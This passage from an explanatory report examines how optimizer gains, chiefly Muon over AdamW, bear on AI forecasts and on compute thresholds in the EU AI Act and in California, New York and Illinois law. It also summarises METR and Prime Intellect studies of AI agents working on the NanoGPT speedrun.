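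Whether gains depend on scale also matters for policies that try to slow AI. Forethought argues that if most gains do, limiting the size of training runs would hold back progress more than people had thought, and governments would have less need to restrict algorithmic research. If compute kept growing, trying to suppress algorithmic discoveries would be less effective, because they would become easier to make. But a limit on training runs would not stop a developer from getting the full benefit of a better optimizer that works at every scale.

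### What AI agents have found so far

AI systems could change these estimates by finding better optimizers faster than people do. Optimizer research suits them in some ways, because a single number measures success and small tests are quick. Two studies from 2026 let agents work on versions of the NanoGPT speedrun.

METR compared agents with human contributors by cost, defining an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a human would produce the same improvement. Agents are better value only below that budget, because they tend to find their best ideas early and then stall.

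To estimate the labor cost, METR interviewed two contributors about six of their records, which took about 14 hours of work per 1% speedup. It also asked a language model to estimate the hours behind each record, then multiplied those estimates by 1.58 because they had been lower than the contributors' own figures. Together, the two methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours per 1% speedup, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

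METR started six models from record 78, which took about 85.6 seconds. Each run had a budget of up to $10,000, including chip costs, and could use 32 H100s for up to five days. Raw scores overstated the progress because timings vary from test to test, so METR retested each of the agents' solutions at least 40 times.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizons were $0. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, which equals three to five days of algorithmic progress at a rate of 3× a year. An agent would need about eighteen successive 1% improvements to match a 1.2× gain.

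Few of the agents' ideas concerned the optimizer. The main changes METR lists include shorter training schedules, a faster data loader, smaller attention windows and small adjustments to Muon's momentum schedule, but no new update rule. The speedrun's maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs." He judged about 70% of the ideas good enough to merge, but those ideas accounted for only 50–60% of the speedup.

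The dollar figures are rough. If a 1% speedup costs $1,000 of human labor, Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120. If it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The agents' setup wasted money, since experiments made up 70–90% of the cost, though METR thinks a cheaper setup would not have produced much larger speedups. The study measures agents working alone, and researchers who use agents as assistants may gain more.

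Prime Intellect gave its agents a task much closer to optimizer research, the speedrun's step-count track. In the first phase, both agents improved on Muon's 3,500 steps, with Claude Code reaching 3,100 and Codex 3,296. The agents' final record of 2,930 steps was 60 below the best human entry. That 2% lead equals about a week of algorithmic progress at 3× a year.

The agents combined known methods well. The best recipe included SOAP and Contra-Muon, a variant that a human contributor had published during the contest. Neither agent improved on the baseline in the phase that required every proposal to pass a novelty check. The researchers intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on the work, and concluded that the agents needed new human records to keep improving.

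The agents also made the same kinds of mistakes that have distorted human researchers' comparisons of optimizers. They sometimes tested a new optimizer without first searching for its learning rate, and Codex stopped some runs before the learning rate had finished falling. They kept adding components and seldom checked whether old ones still helped. Removing the harmful ones improved the agents' record by about 20 steps, a third of their final lead over the human record.

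At METR's labor estimate of $2,500 per 1%, the final 2% lead would take very roughly $5,000 of human work. Prime Intellect's agents used 14,000 chip-hours, so they would have been cheaper only if each chip-hour cost less than 36 cents. If the agents are credited with the entire reduction from 3,500 steps, the break-even price rises to about $3.20. The true break-even price is somewhere between the two, since the agents built on human entries throughout and METR's labor estimate comes from the timed track.

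Both studies show that agents could already tune and combine optimizers but had not yet invented one as important as Muon. The studies tested models available by July 2026, and newer models may do better.

### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues explain why AI might speed up some kinds of research much more than others, and why the effect might be temporary. They expect larger gains where results are cheap to check. Suppose that training has two necessary parts whose compute costs add up. Then

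$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

where *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the efficiencies of the two parts. If AI improves only the second, its share of the cost shrinks and further improvements matter less. When the two parts start with equal costs, even an unlimited improvement in one can only double overall efficiency. They call a burst of progress that ends this way a growth spurt.

Optimizers could go through such a spurt in pretraining. Checking a speedrun result takes minutes, but checking a result for a frontier model may take a very large training run, so agents could produce many optimizers that win on small models while developers could test only a few at full scale. METR notes a second obstacle in the speedrun itself, where original ideas took about eight times as much effort per 1% speedup as ideas copied from elsewhere. Agents that mostly recombine published methods may run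 out of good ones.

If AI sped up optimizer research, compute-based forecasts would change only modestly unless the speedup were very large. Suppose optimizers currently contribute a 2× gain per decade to algorithmic progress of 3× a year. If AI doubled the pace of optimizer research and changed nothing else, algorithmic progress would rise to about 3.2× a year, and a milestone at 1,000 times today's effective compute would arrive less than one month sooner. If AI made optimizer research ten times as fast, delivering a 2× gain every year, the milestone would arrive about six months sooner. That would require a new gain every year as large as the one Moonshot AI originally claimed for Muon, and each gain would have to hold at the scale of the largest training runs.

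## What optimizer gains change for legal compute thresholds

Forecasters can account for a better optimizer by converting training compute into effective compute, but the AI laws of the European Union, California, New York and Illinois use the raw number of operations. A developer who switches from AdamW to a more efficient optimizer can therefore train an equally capable model with fewer operations, which may put the model below the threshold where extra duties begin.

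### The thresholds in force

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators presume if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page (including amendments up to July 27, 2026). The developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research center. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

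The American state laws set the threshold ten times higher. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), it covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes as companies that have trained such a model and earn more than $500 million a year.

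New York's RAISE Act originally combined the 10²⁶-operation threshold with a requirement that the training compute cost more than $100 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version follows California's definition of a covered model. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, lawmakers also replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with California's $500 million revenue test. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

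| Law | Compute line | Extra test for the heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | None, but the Commission can also designate models below the line |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | 10²⁶ operations | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (safety frameworks from January 1, 2028) | 10²⁶ operations | Annual revenue above $500 million |

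Only a few models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP today, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### Whether the optimizer's own operations count

The European Commission (2025) says in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* that developers should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", and in particular any compute that directly contributes to changes in the weights. The optimizer calculates those changes, so its operations should count, though this is an inference from the general wording because the Commission's lists of what to include and leave out do not mention optimizers. California's definition refers to all operations used in training, which on a natural reading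 includes the optimizer's.

In practice, the answer depends on how the developer estimates the total. One method that the Commission accepts multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. For many large language models this comes to about six FLOP per weight per token, and it leaves the optimizer out. The other method starts from the hardware:

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

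A developer can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieve. Whether the estimate includes the optimizer's arithmetic depends on how the developer measures that fraction. On NVIDIA's figures for Kimi K2 with Muon, a developer who counted all the arithmetic would report 5% more compute than one who counted only the model's share.

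Erben and colleagues recommend leaving small operations such as additions and normalization out of compute estimates based on a model's size, because matrix multiplications make up nearly all the work. That reasoning fits AdamW, which does a few simple operations per weight, better than it fits Muon, whose Newton–Schulz iteration consists mostly of matrix multiplications.

A 5% difference matters only very close to the threshold. A model that needs 0.97 × 10²⁵ FLOP without the optimizer's work would need 1.02 × 10²⁵ with it. The Commission asks only that an estimate be accurate to within 30% in the developer's best judgment, so it would probably accept either figure. An inefficient version of Muon could cause a larger discrepancy. If 1,024 chips all repeated the same orthogonalization, as *Dion* warns, the optimizer could perform several times as many operations as the model. The Commission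 lets developers ignore activations (a model's intermediate results) that they recompute to save memory, but it lists no such exemption for repeated optimizer work. Developers have a strong reason to avoid this waste anyway, since they pay for the chips.

Compute used to invent an optimizer does not count towards any model's legal total. The Commission exempts exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques, on the grounds that only the lessons humans learn carry over. The same exemption would probably cover most trial runs for finding a learning rate. A developer could use 10²⁴ FLOP to tune Muon and save 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the final run, and the legal count would fall by the full 2 × 10²⁴.

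### How lawmakers can move the line

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which it adopts itself under powers granted by the AI Act. The Commission's *Recital 111* page gives similar reasons and adds that benchmarks of model capability should supplement the threshold.

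The article does not specify whether better algorithms should raise or lower the threshold. Covering every model above a fixed level of capability requires lowering the threshold as developers learn to reach that level with less compute. But the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the aim as continuing to single out the most advanced models, which usually requires raising the threshold because those models use more compute every year.

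Erben and colleagues favor raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. They argue that the current threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators have the staff to examine only a few. Their projections of the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to about 2,000. They accept that algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the threshold, but limited regulatory capacity and the possibility that society adapts to once-dangerous capabilities are reasons to raise it.

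California's law calls for annual updates to its definitions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. New York has already changed its definitions, before its law takes effect. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the original act on December 19, 2025 and the amended version on March 27, 2026. In those three months or so, the legal definition of a large developer changed much more than the optimizers AdamW and Muon did.

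### A model that needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Suppose training a model to a certain quality with AdamW would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table shows how much compute the same model would need with Muon under different estimates of Muon's gain. The last column assumes that 20% of the original compute goes to training after pretraining, about the share Erben and colleagues report for DeepSeek-R1, and that Muon saves nothing there.

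| Muon's gain | Measured by | Compute if the saving covers everything (FLOP) | Compute if it covers only pretraining (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | Wen and colleagues, 1.2 billion weights | 1.09 × 10²⁵ | 1.11 × 10²⁵ |
| 1.3× | Wen and colleagues, 300 to 520 million weights | 0.92 × 10²⁵ | 0.98 × 10²⁵ |
| 1.4× | Wen and colleagues, 130 million weights | 0.86 × 10²⁵ | 0.93 × 10²⁵ |
| 2× | Moonshot AI's rounded claim | 0.60 × 10²⁵ | 0.72 × 10²⁵ |

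The model stays above the EU threshold with a 1.1× gain and falls below it with any of the others. The break-even gain is 1.2× if the saving covers everything and 1.26× if it covers only pretraining. Both are within the range of 1.1× to 1.3× that the best-tuned comparisons support, so the evidence is not enough to determine whether this model would be covered. The uncertainty is greater because the largest of those comparisons with a numerical gain used about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, one ten-thousandth of the compute in this example.

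A developer can comply without knowing the optimizer gain, because the legal count is the number of operations in the actual run. The gain matters to a regulator who wants to know how many models a better optimizer has moved below the threshold. With a gain of *g*, those are the models that would have needed between 10²⁵ and *g* × 10²⁵ FLOP with AdamW. If models were spread evenly on a log scale between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, a gain of 1.1× would move 4% of them below the threshold, 1.3× would move 11%, and 2× would move 30%.

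A regulator could try to offset gains from a better optimizer by lowering the threshold by the same factor, for example from 10²⁵ to 0.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a 2× gain. The lower threshold would also cover developers who still use AdamW and whose models are no more capable than before. Counting "AdamW-equivalent" compute would avoid that, but the regulator would have to choose a conversion factor. Published estimates range from 1.1× to 2×, and developers near the threshold would have a financial interest in which factor the regulator chose.

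### Three years of other progress

Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss has fallen about threefold a year. Three years at that rate would give a 27-fold reduction, so a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. A 2× gain from one optimizer within those three years would account for 21% of the reduction on a log scale, a 1.3× gain for 8%, and a 1.1× gain for 3%. If the compute needed for a given capability instead fell 10× a year, Epoch AI's recent best guess, the three-year reduction would be 1,000-fold and the 2× gain's share would fall to 10%.

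A threshold tied to a fixed level of capability would have to fall quickly even if no one had invented Muon. Without the optimizer's 2× gain, the 27× gain would be 13.5×, and the threshold would still drop to 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

A threshold of 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP would start to catch models that aren't considered advanced. To illustrate its counting methods, the Commission estimates the training compute of several models with around one billion weights. One of them used 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above the threshold, although the model is hundreds of times smaller than Llama 3 405B. Erben and colleagues worry about the same problem and suggest that a lower threshold might need extra conditions, such as a date of development, to avoid catching old systems.

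A threshold that followed the frontier would rise instead. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grows four- to fivefold a year, or 64-fold to 125-fold over three years. Over that period, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would rise to between 6.4 × 10²⁶ and 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The thresholds under the two policies would then differ by about 1,700× to 3,400×. A 2× optimizer gain accounts for about 9% of that gap on a log scale, so a regulator's choice between the two aims affects who is covered far more than Muon does.

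Erben and colleagues calculate that a regulator who reviews the threshold every six months has to allow for frontier compute doubling between reviews. An optimizer that halved the compute needed to train a model would offset six months of that growth, and a 1.2× gain would offset about six weeks.

### Spending the saving on a stronger model

The example assumed that the developer wanted a fixed level of quality, but frontier developers usually want the best model they can train within their compute budget. If the developer keeps its budget at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and switches to Muon, it gets a model that would have taken between 1.3 and 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP with AdamW. The model is more capable, and its training compute is still above the legal threshold.

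Erben and colleagues report that the industry has tended to reinvest efficiency gains in larger models. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, which supports this. It would have grown slowly or fallen if developers had used algorithmic progress to cut their spending. A better optimizer is therefore unlikely to move the largest developers outside the law's scope.

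A better optimizer matters more for developers with smaller budgets. A developer with a budget of 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP is below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP whether it uses AdamW or Muon. With AdamW, its model would be slightly weaker than the weakest model the threshold covers. If Muon gives a 1.3× gain, its model would match one trained with 1.17 × 10²⁵ FLOP using AdamW, which would be covered. The developer's duties would not change, even though its model would be as capable as models that were covered when every developer used AdamW.

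A developer might also cut its compute to stay below the threshold. Erben and colleagues consider this unattractive because less compute limits what the model can do. A better optimizer can make up for some of the cut, but one that is twice as efficient only makes up for halving the compute. A developer that needed 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP with AdamW would still need 2.5 × 10²⁵ with that optimizer, so it could not get below 10²⁵ without giving up some quality.

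### How much compute inventing an optimizer takes

Some proposals go further than reporting duties and would cap the compute that anyone can use. A cap might also slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need compute for their experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this idea on past inventions. He cataloged 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including some that those models took over from their predecessors. For each one, he added up the compute for all the models trained in the original paper and estimated the speed of the hardware. These are some of the results:

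| Innovation | Compute used (FLOP) | Hardware speed (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW (2017) | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 329 |
| Transformer (2017) | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| Rotary position encoding (2021) | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1,000 |
| SwiGLU (2020) | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 1,440 |
| Flash Attention (2022) | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| Chinchilla scaling law (2022) | 1.1 × 10²³ | no estimate |
| Multi-token prediction (2024), which trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.9 × 10²³ | no estimate |
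| ZeRO (2019), which divides the data that training needs among chips | negligible | 50,000 |

AdamW is the only new update rule in the catalog, and only two of the 27 innovations with a measurable amount of compute used less. Eight H100 chips would perform its 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations in about 37 minutes at full speed, or in one to three hours at the 20–60% of peak speed that Erben and colleagues consider typical. Those operations total less than 1/500,000 of the EU threshold.

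Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under different caps. Capping total compute at the amount used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of them, as would capping hardware at eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips probably won't do so in rival countries either. If anything, these estimates overstate the effect of a cap, because researchers could have run smaller experiments or used their chips for longer.

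The catalog may also understate how much a compute cap would slow progress. It covers only the published experiments behind successful ideas, not failed attempts or later tests at larger scale. Among innovations whose compute could be measured, the amount used grew about 2.5× a year. At that rate, the median would be around 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level might slow progress noticeably. The catalog also excludes innovations from closed models, as well as Muon, which neither Llama 3 nor DeepSeek-V3 used.

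Muon fits the pattern of inventions that needed little compute. Its first speedrun record took about 25 minutes on eight H100s, the limit under the stricter of these caps. Training the contest's original baseline, with 124 million weights and 10 billion tokens, takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Barnett's example of a cap, 10²¹ FLOP a month, would let a researcher run that baseline about 130 times a month.

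Checking that an optimizer works at large scale takes far more compute. Moonshot AI's five scaling runs used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP for each optimizer, not counting tuning. Training Moonlight took about 8 × 10²² FLOP, which is 80 months of the example budget. A cap would interfere much more with validating an optimizer than with inventing one. This could matter because Muon's advantage is small enough that researchers still dispute its size. But a developer exempt from the cap, or based in a country without one, could do the validation and publish the result.

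Ordinary legal thresholds would not affect optimizer research, because they apply to the compute used to train a single model, and optimizer researchers train many small ones. Prime Intellect's agents used about 14,000 chip-hours on the speedrun. If those were H100s running at full speed, the whole project would have used 5 × 10²² FLOP, spread over about 10,000 runs.

### Arguments over compute thresholds

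Erben and colleagues defend thresholds as a way to decide which models regulators should examine. Developers can estimate training compute before they start, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing the model's design. Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so the duties fall on companies that can afford them. Erben and colleagues recommend aiming for the 10 to 20 most advanced models instead of tracking a fixed level of capability, which gets harder as algorithms improve. Lennart Heim, a co-author, had already argued for compute thresholds with Leonie Koessler in 2024.

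If a legal threshold depends on how developers rank by compute, an optimizer gain they all share does little harm because it leaves their order unchanged. Muon is public, so leading developers can all adopt it. A secret optimizer would be a bigger problem, because its owner could rank below competitors whose models are weaker.

The case against thresholds is strongest where capability comes from sources that add little to the compute count. Some of these sources produce much larger gains than any measured for optimizers. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the parent model in distillation, the method that let DistilBERT train with much less compute than BERT. If the developer trains on private text generated by another model, however, the compute for generating that text does count. Later training stages can also use little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one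 stage of training for Tülu 405B, a version of Llama 3.1 405B, took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or one eighty-thousandth of the original model's compute. It raised the average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2. They call that gain marginal, but warn that similar techniques can greatly improve particular skills.

Critics can also point out that a training threshold misses any capability a model may gain after training by spending more compute on each answer. Erben and colleagues concede that these changes have weakened the link between pretraining compute and capability, but they think other measures work less well as early warnings.

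The obvious remedy for an outdated threshold is to revise it regularly. Erben and colleagues consider tying it to the frontier, for example by setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run. Such a threshold would adjust automatically, but developers could not easily plan around it, and leading companies might time their disclosures to influence it. Erben and colleagues lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, with reviews twice a year.

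Such a body would need better evidence on algorithmic progress. Erben and colleagues ask whether regulators could pay for ablation studies, since most researchers can't afford them. The cost looks manageable for optimizers. Extending Khona and colleagues' comparison of AdamW and Muon to measure the compute gain would take about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The Commission put the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run at tens of millions of euros in 2024, so the comparison would cost a few million. The regulator would then have a gain measured at a scale several hundred times closer to the legal threshold than existing measurements.

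Capability tests avoid the conversion problem because they measure the finished model, however its developer trained it. Under the AI Act, a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP can already be classified as posing systemic risk if tests show high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission designates it based on other criteria. Developers can also argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. But regulators cannot test a model before it exists. Erben and colleagues think developers usually know that a model will cross the threshold one to three weeks before its main training run begins, and the run itself can take months. A compute threshold gives regulators that early notice, and tests can correct the classification afterwards.

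A revenue test also does not depend on the choice of optimizer. But the tests in California, New York and Illinois do not keep a developer under the heavier duties if a better optimizer takes it below the compute threshold, because those duties apply only to developers that exceed both the revenue and compute thresholds. Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model with AdamW and 0.92 × 10²⁶ with Muon. If it uses Muon, it is no longer a frontier developer under these laws, unless another of its models is above the compute threshold. A law that applied to companies exceeding either threshold would still cover it, but would also cover large companies that train only small models.

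Neither version would cover a small company that reaches dangerous capabilities with little compute. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature says that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need more legislation.
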